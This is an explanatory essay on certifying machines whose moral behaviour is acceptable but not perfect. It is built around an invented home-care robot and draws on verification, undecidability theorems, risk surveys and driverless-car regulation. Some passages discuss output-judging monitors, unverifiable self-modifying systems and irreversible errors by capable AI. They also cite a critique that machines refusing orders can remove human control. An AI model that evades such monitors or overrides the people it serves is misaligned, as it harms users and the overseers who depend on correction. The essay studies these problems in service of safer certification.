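# Certifying machines whose moral behaviour is acceptable but not perfect

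## Machines, moral errors and certificates: the basic ideas

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines whose own choices respect moral norms. Both philosophers and computer scientists work in the field. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, counted 48 machines that, by the end of the 2010s, researchers had either built or described in enough detail for someone else to build. If such a machine sometimes chooses wrongly, a certifying authority has to decide whether people may rely on it. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, leave aside the choice of moral theory and ask how a society that has settled what a machine ought to do can make sure that the machine does it.

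### The care robot and its errors

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype home-care robot that illustrates the problem. The robot, from the ALMI research project, has wheels and an arm, and supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The project team chose its two tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The robot helps its user cook a simple pasta dish by fetching ingredients and reminding them of the next step. It also calls emergency support if there is a fire or if it finds the user lying on the floor, and after a fall it can check whether the user agrees to the call.

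Imagine a commercial robot of this kind working in many private homes. (The robot and any error limits attached to it are invented for illustration.) A moral error is a choice by a machine that breaks a moral norm it had to respect. Suppose the user slips, is awake and unhurt, and tells the robot not to call anyone. If the robot's requirements protect that refusal, calling anyway is a moral error, even if the user is later glad of the visit. The definition depends on the choice and the norm, so a moral error need not do any harm. Ignoring a user who asks for help is also a moral error, and most people would think it a worse one.

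Other things can go wrong in that kitchen without being moral errors. The gripper may jam on a packet of pasta while the room is empty, a malfunction that wrongs nobody. The user may fall and break a hip while the robot is in the next room. If the robot could not have prevented the fall and calls for help at once, the user is harmed but the robot has made no moral error. A fault can also injure someone without the machine making any choice. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, give the example of a toaster that electrocutes the person who switches it on. The toaster is defective, and product liability law already covers such defects.

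Choices on which reasonable people disagree are harder. Suppose the user is on the floor, says no to the call, and seems confused. One experienced nurse would phone immediately, while another would sit down beside her and ask again in a few minutes. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, want regulators to distinguish such cases from clearly ethical or clearly unethical behaviour, and they list agreement on the boundaries among the unsolved problems. Until someone settles the matter in writing, an assessor has no basis for scoring either response as an error. Some writers would bar machines from acting on their own in such cases, which here would leave the user on the floor. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that declining to act is itself a moral decision.

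Technical and moral errors can overlap. If the speech recogniser turns "no" into "yes" and the robot phones, it has still overridden a refusal, which is a moral error by the definition above, though its cause is technical. Fisher and colleagues observe that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. A car might speed, for example, because it has the wrong speed limit on record or because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. The reason matters for the repair and for deciding who is liable, but the misheard refusal still counts as a moral error.

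### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorted machines by how ethics enters into their operation. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose operation helps or harms people, intentionally or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has moral considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right sum. An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out the ethically relevant facts in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even where principles conflict. A *full ethical agent*, such as a normal adult human, can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

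One machine can belong to several kinds. The care robot affects its user's health merely by being there. A speed limit on its arm is implicit ethics, and weighing a refusal against a possible head injury would be explicit ethics.

A machine that has an impact but makes no choices, such as the watch, has no moral behaviour to certify, so ordinary product rules are enough. Full ethical agents also fall outside certification. Moor did not expect them in the foreseeable future, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) describes a "huge gulf" between them and explicit agents, and no assessor has a test for free will. That leaves implicit and explicit agents, which Dyrkolbotn and colleagues show need different guarantees. The maker of an implicit agent must show that certain acts never occur. Nobody can list every permitted act of an explicit agent in advance, so its maker must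 show that certain considerations always enter into the decision. For example, the maker of a robotic floor cleaner that can reason about toddlers and stairs might show that it always takes the danger to the child into account, yet be unable to guarantee that it will never push a child down the stairs.

They also object that Moor distinguishes implicit from explicit agents by their internal reasoning, which is a serious problem for certification because a regulator often cannot see it. They propose an external test instead. A machine is an explicit agent if some theory of which actions are ethical predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory does, and if it is impossible to guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions. A machine with a complete proof of good conduct therefore counts as implicit, however clever it is, and anyone who certifies an explicit agent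 in this sense is certifying something that may err.

How many current machines are explicit is debatable. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, holds that most current AI applications, from autonomous vehicles to content filters, are implicit, because their moral behaviour consists of hard-coded safety constraints. This description fits a content filter better than a language-model agent, whose response to a morally loaded request results from training and can change with the wording. Either way, people remain responsible. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) argues that because explicitly ethical systems are not full moral agents, the developer or deployer must ensure that the systems' reasoning is ethical.

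### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means showing that those requirements are the right ones for the people affected. A robot can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose a requirement forbids the care robot to call for help until a fallen user agrees. Engineers might correctly prove that the robot always obeys, but the requirement would still be bad, because an unconscious user cannot agree and would lie there until somebody visited.

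Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system, process or organisation meets a standard. Fisher and colleagues stress that it is a legal rather than a scientific assessment, and usually involves external review. A certificate holds only within an operating domain, which is the set of tasks, places, users and conditions it covers. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a humanoid care robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes, who must follow a strict diet. Fetching whatever food the user asks for may be good service in a private kitchen but a moral error in that centre, so a certificate for one does not cover the other.

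### Product certificates and personal licences

Charisi and colleagues compare how societies already certify things and people that could do harm. A tool's certificate confirms that the tool works within set parameters when properly cared for, and that its manufacturer took the steps needed to avoid or minimise foreseeable risks. A person's licence depends on an examination of the understanding and skill the job demands, and in some professions that examination is ongoing.

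These support different predictions about future conduct. A new chainsaw has the same design and parts as the ones that passed, so it should behave like them if its owner follows the manual. The certificate is no guide to what happens outside the manual. A driving test samples a short stretch of driving, yet the licence covers decades on roads that the examiner never saw. Predicting that far ahead relies mostly on untested assumptions that the candidate wants to stay alive, has no wish to hurt anyone and will recognise trouble of a kind she has never met. Fisher and colleagues collect such assumptions from aviation, where, for example, nobody tests whether pilots would notice that a wing had come off. Software has none of these traits unless somebody builds them in. Charisi and colleagues add that it also has no motive of its own to behave well; the motive comes from designers, users and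 regulators.

A regulator cannot simply give a machine the human exam. A written exam works for people because their memories are limited and they have to reason, whereas a program could store all the answers and still be unable to apply them. Fisher and colleagues instead use the human licence as a source of requirements. The regulator lists what the licence examines and what it assumes, leaving out some items that apply only to humans, such as a big ego. It then adds the relevant laws with their justified exceptions, considers the equipment a human would operate, and finds a suitable check for each item. Instead of a knowledge test, the machine faces scenarios in which it must use the knowledge. Where the licence covers ethics, engineers verify the software's ethical reasoning component if it has an explicit one. If it does not, they test the machine in ethically demanding scenarios. For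 example, a drone that is about to crash can either cross a forbidden boundary into empty land or respect the boundary and come down on people.

The care robot needs something from both traditions. Copies of one software version are far more alike than nurses from one school, so evidence about one copy bears on all of them, and a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all. But private homes vary too much for any manual to list the conditions, which is the situation licences exist to handle. If the robots go on learning after delivery, the copies also stop being alike. Fisher and colleagues note that someone would then have to check each new behaviour against the regulations, either with the robot out of service or by methods fast enough to run while it works.

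### Rule-based, learned and hybrid machines

What an assessor can find out about a machine also depends on how it makes its choices. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote in symbols. A learned system, such as a language-model agent, gets its behaviour from training. A hybrid combines the two. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) call the choice between these designs a compromise, because symbolic systems are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones usually scale better. They add that attempts to combine the two still have reliability problems.

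When a system follows written rules, engineers can sometimes prove that no possible run of it breaks a requirement. But Charisi and colleagues point out that programmers have to spell out every piece of common sense, and that encoding an abstract guideline reduces it to a single interpretation. The method therefore suits narrow tasks. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a proof-of-concept system for hospital emergency triage that applies rules specified by clinicians to vital signs, symptoms and other patient data. Staff can examine how it reached a suggestion, and a clinician makes the final judgement.

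A learned system has no such rules to read, so the evidence comes mainly from observing its behaviour across many cases. In 2017 Charisi and colleagues thought that this opacity would probably make learned systems unsuitable for critical uses. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues more narrowly that the available substitutes for verification are informative, but that people routinely treat them as more conclusive than they are.

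The care robot would almost certainly be a hybrid, with learned vision and speech recognition feeding written rules. This limits what a proof about the rules can establish. Engineers may prove that the robot never calls for help when it has registered a refusal. But suppose the recogniser misses one refusal in fifty. The proof doesn't cover that missed refusal, which only tests of the recogniser will reveal. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a different hybrid for robot arms, in which a symbolic check of compliance works alongside a continuous estimate of ethical risk, and that estimate can also be wrong even when the check is exact.

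### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues offer regulators a way to divide an autonomous system into three layers by the type of decision each makes. The *reactions layer* is low-level control, like that of an autopilot; in the care robot, it moves the arm and stops the wheels when someone steps in the way. The *rules layer* applies explicit rules to normal situations, as a pilot follows the rules of the air; in the care robot, it handles reminders and emergency calls. The *principles layer* handles situations that the rules do not cover, or in which following them would be wrong. A pilot uses airmanship in such situations.

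At the reactions layer, a regulator could ask for physical tests, simulations and mathematical analysis of the control system. Model checking, in which software explores every possible execution of a model to find one that breaks a requirement, is less useful here because engineers can only model continuous movement with coarse simplifications. It is more useful at the rules layer. Farrell and colleagues report its use on the decision-making of Care-O-bot, a domestic assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. A regulator could demand such evidence for the care robot's rules, together with a monitor that watches for violations during use. Fisher and colleagues point out that a model-checking result is only as good as the model and the requirement used, and that a monitor that detects a violation as it happens is too late if the violation is unacceptable.

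Regulators can check less at the principles layer than at any other. They could ask when the robot may break a rule, how it recognises such a case and what it does then. If the answer is an explicit ranking of outcomes, engineers can verify that the software follows it. Researchers had made a first attempt at this for unmanned aircraft by 2016. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing this layer. A robot vacuum cleaner hardly needs principles, because it can deal with nearly every surprise by switching itself off. A home assistant does need them, and Fisher and colleagues rate the complexity of its decisions as very high and the amount of existing regulation as low.

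The three layers may not correspond to separate parts of a language-model agent that can be inspected. The scheme allows for this, and is called a framework because the software need not have the same three layers. A regulator can still use it to sort the questions, but would have to answer most of them from the agent's behaviour.

### The order of the work

Certifying the care robot would go roughly as follows. A responsible body hears the people affected, then sets limits on each kind of moral error. Engineers, lawyers, carers and users turn the norms into requirements precise enough to check. Engineers prove what they can about the rule-following parts. For the learned parts, they calculate how many tests are needed to support the claimed error rate, then run them. An independent assessor judges the evidence as a whole. If the robot is certified, monitoring begins, because homes and software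 change. Calinescu and colleagues set out a five-stage process that covers much of the middle of this sequence, from listing the robot's capabilities to verifying its compliance. At any stage, developers may have to return to an earlier one, and a failure they cannot repair stops deployment. None of the five stages sets a tolerated error rate, so that must be decided outside the process.

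## Why the aim is acceptable rather than perfect behaviour

Pragmatic machine ethics describes an aim that many researchers share more than it names a school. They want machines whose conduct people can check and rely on in a bounded task, and they pursue this without waiting for philosophers to settle which moral theory is true or trying to build a full moral agent. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues ask how a machine can meet people's expectations of ethical behaviour, not how anyone could justify those expectations. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), a paper on agents that learn from rewards, notes that people take ethical stances without universal consensus and suggests that intelligent machines may need to do the same.

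Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, call a machine *ethically aligned* if it works in an ethically desirable, or at least acceptable, way. Roughly, this means that its behaviour adequately preserves the interests and values of the people with a stake in it. They concede that this doesn't settle what counts as adequate when those interests conflict, but point out that societies regularly handle such conflicts. Courts, votes and public consultations produce compromises that people accept as good enough to act on, even though they still disagree in principle. They also treat a capacity for ethical reasoning as only one possible means to alignment, and Moor's cash machine is aligned without it.

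For a certifier, behaviour is acceptable if its moral errors stay within limits that a responsible body has set in advance for their kind, frequency and distribution. To give an invented example, the care robot's certificate might allow one needless emergency call per user per year, provided that users with slurred speech do not get many more than other users. No certifier can reasonably demand a perfect robot, which would never call needlessly and never miss a real emergency.

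### Disagreement, ignorance and time

A machine's moral behaviour can be perfect only if every case has a right answer. In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* notes that small changes to the story change people's verdicts a great deal, and that different populations disagree on the answers. An assessor has no correct output to test against in such cases, so the paper proposes checking that the software correctly applies whichever ethical theory its designers chose, for example by always picking the option that the theory ranks as least bad. It also proposes checking that the software acts correctly in particular scenarios where the right action is clear, such as getting people out of a burning house.

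Moral disagreement has limits, though. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, point out that all plausible ethical theories condemn killing people for fun, and that there is broad if not universal agreement on the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics. A care robot will also face far more routine requests, such as fetching a glass of water, than dilemmas like the trolley problem. Disputed cases are therefore a reason to restrict what a certificate covers rather than to refuse all certificates.

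Even where a right answer exists, the machine may lack the facts to find it. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, imagine that you see a villain trying to switch a trolley onto a track where people are working, and that you can stop her only by shooting her. The switch has rusted and will not move, so your shot would injure her for nothing, but nobody in your position could have known that. If perfection means always choosing what turns out best, people and machines both fail here. A certifier therefore needs norms that refer to what the machine could have found out. Suppose the care robot's user asks for her usual painkiller an hour after her daughter gave her one. Fetching the pill is a moral error if the robot was required to ask about earlier doses and did not, but bad luck if it asked and she had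 forgotten the first one.

A machine also has limited time to decide how to act. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the difficulty with a salad bar. Judging 30 ingredients separately takes 30 decisions. But two ingredients can be delicious alone and horrible together, so being sure of the best salad requires considering every combination. There are 2^30 − 1 (1,073,741,823) combinations, which would take about 34 years at one per second, and each further ingredient doubles the work. Moral choices often have the same structure, because the effect of one action depends on which others accompany it. From this and similar results about causal inference, logic and learning, Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

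These results concern the worst case and matter only when the problem is large. A robot with five permitted responses to a fall can compare them all in an instant. For larger problems, Stenseke recommends settling for what is good enough given the available resources.

### What the undecidability results rule out

Computer scientists have also proved that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, and several writers apply these proofs to moral behaviour. The proofs are correct, but people often draw stronger conclusions from them than the proofs support.

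In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. One example of such a property is "never outputs an action that breaks this rule".

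Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give the intuition behind the proof. Suppose a perfect verifier could read any program and report whether it always behaves well. Someone could then write a program that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "good", and behaves well if the verdict is "bad". The verifier is wrong either way, so no perfect verifier exists.

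Englert and colleagues turn this into a moral problem. A villain who claims to have reformed writes the control software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot must keep her in custody if the software could ever send a trolley towards the workers, and must release her otherwise. The code determines which choice is right, but no algorithm can choose correctly for every program she might have written. This remains true even if she truthfully promises that the software always finishes quickly. She could have written a program that measures the length of its input, runs some other program for that number of steps, and throws the switch only if the other program stops in time. Every run would be short, but to know whether any input causes a disaster, the robot would have to know whether the other program ever stops, which is the halting problem.

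The theorems concern methods that must work for every possible program, including programs written to defeat them. They do not rule out proving a claim about one particular program, which engineers do regularly. Englert and colleagues accept this, and recommend that producers of intelligent machines be required to submit a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Suppose the care robot's emergency rules depend on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user is lying down and whether she has refused help. That makes 2^20 combinations, about a million, and a computer can quickly check the robot's response to each one.

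Larger systems need a different approach. Melo and colleagues observe that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed size, so in principle someone could check every input, but even a 100-bit input has about 10^30 possible values, far too many to check in practice. They suggest running a judge program on each output and, whenever the judge rejects one, substituting a default that it approves. The system then never produces an output that the judge rejects, but it runs more slowly, and somebody still has to write a judge whose judgements are morally right. For a care robot, the default could not simply be to do nothing.

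Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that guarantees of this sort can never be combined into a general one. An exhaustive search can settle whether a fixed finite system is safe, although it may take impossibly long, as it would for chess, which has roughly 10^44 positions. But no algorithm can settle whether a safety property holds across all possible finite hardware configurations. And under some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can be given a lasting certificate.

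For care robots, the need to certify one software version for one task, and to reassess before anyone installs the next version, is more a sensible rule than an obstacle. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to release a machine that rewrites itself without restriction.

Researchers also dispute how far the theorems reach. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether we can decide that an arbitrary machine is moral, so the question may be decidable. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) uses the halting problem to argue that machines can't be moral. That conclusion is too strong, because the lack of a method for every case does not show that a machine gets any particular case wrong. We also don't judge a nurse to be less moral for being unable to solve the halting problem.

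### The cost of waiting

If perfection is out of reach, insisting on it means never using the machine, and that does harm too. The best-known attempt to estimate such harm concerns driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed more than 35,000 people in 2015 and injured 2.4 million, according to the National Safety Council figures in *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), a press release from the research organisation RAND. Two RAND researchers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared how many people would die if the cars were allowed on the road once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

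RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes a model that covered 500 scenarios with different assumptions about the cars' introduction, adoption and improvement. The early rule could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long term under any of the conditions that Kalra and Groves explored.

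Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would prevent only about 3,500 deaths a year at the 2015 toll, even if they replaced every human driver overnight. The larger totals depend on the assumption that the cars improve faster once they are in use. If developers could improve them just as fast on test tracks and in simulation, waiting would lead to far fewer additional deaths.

The argument also needs a common unit of harm and a *comparator*, the person, group or system that the machine is measured against. Kalra and Groves used the average driver as the comparator and deaths as the unit. Moral errors are harder to add up. If a care robot overrides fewer refusals than human carers do but ignores more requests for help, no single total shows whether the robot or the carers do better. The people who suffer from the early errors also may not be the ones who benefit from the later improvements.

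The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a comparable argument about war. Arkin did not expect military robots to be perfectly ethical, but thought that they could behave better than human soldiers and that this would be enough to justify them. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) gives the example that robots that followed the laws of war would not murder, rape or pillage in the villages they captured. The comparison is persuasive for crimes that arise from rage or greed, but much less so for errors that a soldier would rarely make, such as mistaking a farmer with a rake for a gunman.

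Armies can also punish soldiers. Englert and colleagues fear that governments will want autonomous weapons because nobody is clearly responsible for what they do, and will then cite the undecidability theorem to excuse an atrocity as "an unfortunate yet provably unavoidable exception". They would prefer that nobody develop such weapons. Their worry applies to any tolerated error rate, which can easily become an excuse. A certificate that allows one needless call a year should not excuse the maker from finding out why that call happened.

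### Would safe machines be enough?

Some critics think that machine ethics has the wrong goal. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that designers should make machines safe and law-abiding instead of having them deliberate about right and wrong, and that a machine with human-like morals would sometimes act immorally, as humans do. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019) dispute the case for *artificial moral agents*, by which they mean robots that do their own moral reasoning about more than safety. As Stenseke recounts their argument, a machine can work in a morally charged setting without making moral decisions. A heart monitor, for example, only has to report to the doctors. A safe machine would also prevent much of the harm that a moral machine would. And a machine that refuses bad orders can take away control that people need, like a car with a breathalyser that will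 not start for a driver fleeing violence.

Much of this is good advice. If a simple interlock does the job, nobody should replace it with moral reasoning. But safety does not settle the care robot's hardest choices. The safest policy is to call for help after any fall, even if the user refuses it. Either a designer beforehand or the robot on the spot has to weigh her safety against her right to decide. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues add that most important norms are too vague and dependent on context to be much use without interpretation.

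Demanding safety also does not remove the need to tolerate errors, because fall detectors miss some falls. Stenseke sees merit in the critique but replies that people need concrete examples of moral machines before they can judge whether they want them. Yampolskiy's point about human immorality is best read as a warning against adopting average human conduct as the standard without further thought.

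Miles Brundage's 2014 objection is harder to answer because it is largely right. Brundage argues that machine ethics cannot guarantee ethical behaviour, given the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world, and that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society. But Brundage also accepts that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations, which is enough for certification if someone can measure the improvement. Brundage is still right about society, because a local council might stop sending human carers once it had a fleet of well-behaved care robots, and no test of the robots would reveal that.

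### Acting without agreement

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, two founders of machine ethics, say that we may not want machines to act on their own where people disagree about the ethics. Leaving those decisions to people prevents a machine from imposing one side of a dispute, and it works well when a person can respond in time. Ben Byford, a co-author of the same paper, points out that people cannot react fast enough in many domains, and that passengers in a driverless car may not be alert enough to take over.

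In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with both Andersons, Michael Anderson says that if two duties are very closely matched and time runs out, the machine can pick either. A care robot could do slightly better by phoning a nurse and, if nobody answers within, say, two minutes, following a default that the user chose when she was well. An assessor could then check whether the robot followed this procedure, even if ethicists still disagreed about the case.

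Anderson is stricter about deep learning systems. He doubts that anyone will be able to guarantee that they behave ethically, and thinks they are unlikely to be acceptable without a guarantee. People have adopted them anyway, so he was wrong if he meant this as a forecast. Requiring a guarantee would also rule out the care robot's speech recogniser, however few errors it made.

### When one error is too many

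Everything so far assumes that people survive a machine's errors and can learn from them. A very capable system might make an error that nobody could reverse, and then a low error rate is little reassurance. If each decision carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of such an error, a system that makes a million decisions has about a 63% chance of making at least one. Gumbau Mezquita's result also rules out a general method for telling in advance whether a system that freely rewrites itself will stay safe.

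Defenders of the pragmatic approach have no good reply to this objection. It shows that an error limit is the wrong tool for systems of this kind, though not that any particular system will fail. Developers would have to restrict what these systems can do until the possible harm is bounded, or not deploy them.

The first condition for tolerating a machine's moral errors is that the harm they can cause is limited. This condition usually holds in a private home. If a robot calls an ambulance needlessly, it wastes a trip and embarrasses the user, and even the worst mistake affects one household. But a faulty update that reaches ten thousand robots overnight can cause the same mistake in ten thousand homes. The limit on harm therefore depends on how the maker releases software as well as on what a single robot can do.

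Someone must also be able to correct mistakes. A user can cancel a needless call, but for the gravest errors, such as those that cause a death, correction can only mean that investigators find the cause and the maker prevents a repetition. That requires reliable records, so Englert and colleagues want every intelligent machine to keep a signed event log, much like an aircraft's flight recorder.

The realistic alternative must also be worse. A robot that misses one fall in a hundred (an invented rate) is a great improvement for someone who would otherwise lie on the kitchen floor until a neighbour noticed, but it may be no improvement for someone with a nurse in the next room. Because the same robot can be acceptable in one home and unacceptable in another, its maker should have to supply evidence about the care people would get without it.

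## Setting limits on moral error

A certification body that tolerates some moral errors has to say which errors and how many. It lists the errors the machine could make, grades them by severity, decides what kind of limit to set for each, and records who made these decisions and why.

The body could draw up the care robot's list by going through its tasks and asking how the robot might wrong someone by acting, by doing nothing or by picking a bad moment. Users and carers will think of errors that engineers miss, such as reminding someone aloud about incontinence pads in front of visitors.

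The grade depends on how much harm an error does, but also on whether anyone can put it right and whether the person can protect herself. An unconscious woman cannot tell the robot that it has misjudged her. A robot that overrides a refusal may leave its user unharmed, but it takes away a decision that was hers. The body might settle on three classes, with limits that are purely illustrative:

- **Class A:** the robot fails to call help for an unresponsive person who has fallen. Limit: 1 in 1,000 such cases.
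- **Class B:** the robot overrides a competent refusal of help, meaning a refusal by someone able to understand and weigh the decision. Limit: 1 in 100 such refusals.
- **Class C:** the robot interrupts its user needlessly. Limit: 1 in 20 interruptions.

A single limit on total errors would not work. A robot that phoned for help after every fall would make no class A errors, but it would override everyone who refused a call. Class C errors are measured as a fraction of the robot's own interruptions, so a maker could lower the rate by adding useful but trivial interruptions. A robot that interrupts 40 times a day could disturb its user needlessly twice a day and still comply, so the body might also cap the daily number.

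### Comparing the machine with a person

A limit can be based on what people already achieve instead of a set rate. For driverless cars, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government published a draft in June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" such drivers, the lowest level the Act allows.

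How strict the standard is depends heavily on which human driver the cars are compared with. Average drivers include people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a careful and competent driver is a stricter comparator. The Law Commissions, which reviewed the subject before the Act, had offered two alternatives: the cars could be required to be as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or to be safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that.

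Nobody has defined a careful and competent driver precisely. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining one as a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner. The British draft instead lists ten principles of behaviour, such as responding to hazards proactively and adapting to the weather. *Automated vehicles* explains that the draft sets no numerical target because British fleets will be too small for some years to yield statistically significant results, collision records are patchy in some regions, and crash figures arrive too late to inform authorisation decisions. The government believes that cars which behave like careful drivers will also be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible, but a machine may make mistakes that no careful person would, so the yearly monitoring that the Act requires will have to test the assumption.

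The United Nations rules for fully automated driving, which the UN's forum on vehicle regulations approved in June 2026, use the same comparator. Manufacturers would have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system and report on performance after sale. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal treaty notice (United Nations, 2026) gives a slower timetable for the main regulation, draft No. 185. It counts as adopted only if no more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it remains pending until the end of January 2027.

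Manufacturers will also have considerable freedom to decide what a competent and careful driver would do. Under a proposed amendment to the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer should explain how it decides this, and no single approach is presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore measure their cars against different standards. UN Regulation 157 of 2021, an older and narrower rule, gives them less freedom. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation supplies two mathematical models of a driver for three kinds of motorway event. These models are used to separate preventable crashes, which the system must avoid, from the rest.

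Comparators are harder to use for the care robot. Police forces count road deaths, but home-care services are unlikely to count how often carers override refusals by people competent to make them. Somebody would have to observe carers at work first. If hurried carers turned out to override such refusals routinely, matching them would be a poor aim for the robot.

### Absolute rates and the risk people say they accept

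An absolute rate, such as 1 in 1,000, needs no data about humans, but somebody has to justify the number. One possible basis for it is public opinion, which researchers have studied mostly for automated cars.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in public places in China. About half judged risks from human-driven cars, and the rest judged the same risks from self-driving cars. Each person saw a series of death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people a year down to 1 in 10 million, and said how acceptable each was. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each rate, then compared the rates at which the two kinds of car were equally acceptable. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths.

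In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found a ratio of 5.5 for deaths, against 4.7 in the Chinese data. Half of the Chinese respondents would accept self-driving cars only at a death rate 376 times lower than the actual rate on Chinese roads, and half would accept human driving only at a rate about 90 times lower, even though people in China travel by road every day. A regulator who took these answers literally would have to ban human drivers too. The ratio between the two kinds of car is more useful, because whatever makes people understate the risk they tolerate probably affects both answers.

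In the first study of *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans to set the minimum safety at which they would accept a ride from a ride-hailing company, either in a self-driving car or with a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which RAND's model supported allowing the cars on the road. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving higher demanded safer cars.

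A second study, of 896 people, used percentiles instead and had similar results. In the third, with 1,925 people, the researchers told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants placed their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change detectably. Overconfidence therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Shariff and colleagues also point to a general aversion to algorithms, and warn that people answering hypothetical questions may behave differently once the cars are on the road.

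In a British survey of 1,000 people from December 2024, 36.8% would use a car exactly as safe as a competent and careful driver, which is the legal standard. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that the share rose to 56.5% for a slightly safer car and about 75% for a much safer one. Familiarity may not lower these demands soon. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that U.S. drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis between 2019 and 2025.

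Most of these questions are about whether the respondent would ride in the car. A cautious person can decline to ride but may still encounter the car as a pedestrian, and neither passengers' nor pedestrians' preferences settle what a regulator should allow. The surveys are better evidence of whether people will use a machine that meets the limit. If most older people would switch off a care robot that is only as good as a visiting carer, the maker has a practical reason to do better.

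### Reduction as far as practicable, and outright bans

A fixed rate gives a maker no reason to improve once it has met the rate. British workplace law addresses this by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, the courts have allowed an employer to omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive combines this duty with fixed rates. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as generally intolerable and one below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, it expects employers to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

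If a second microphone costing a few pounds would halve the number of refusals that the care robot mishears, the maker would have to fit it, even if the robot already met the class B limit. The weakness of this form is that an outsider cannot easily tell what is practicable, because the maker knows far more about the costs.

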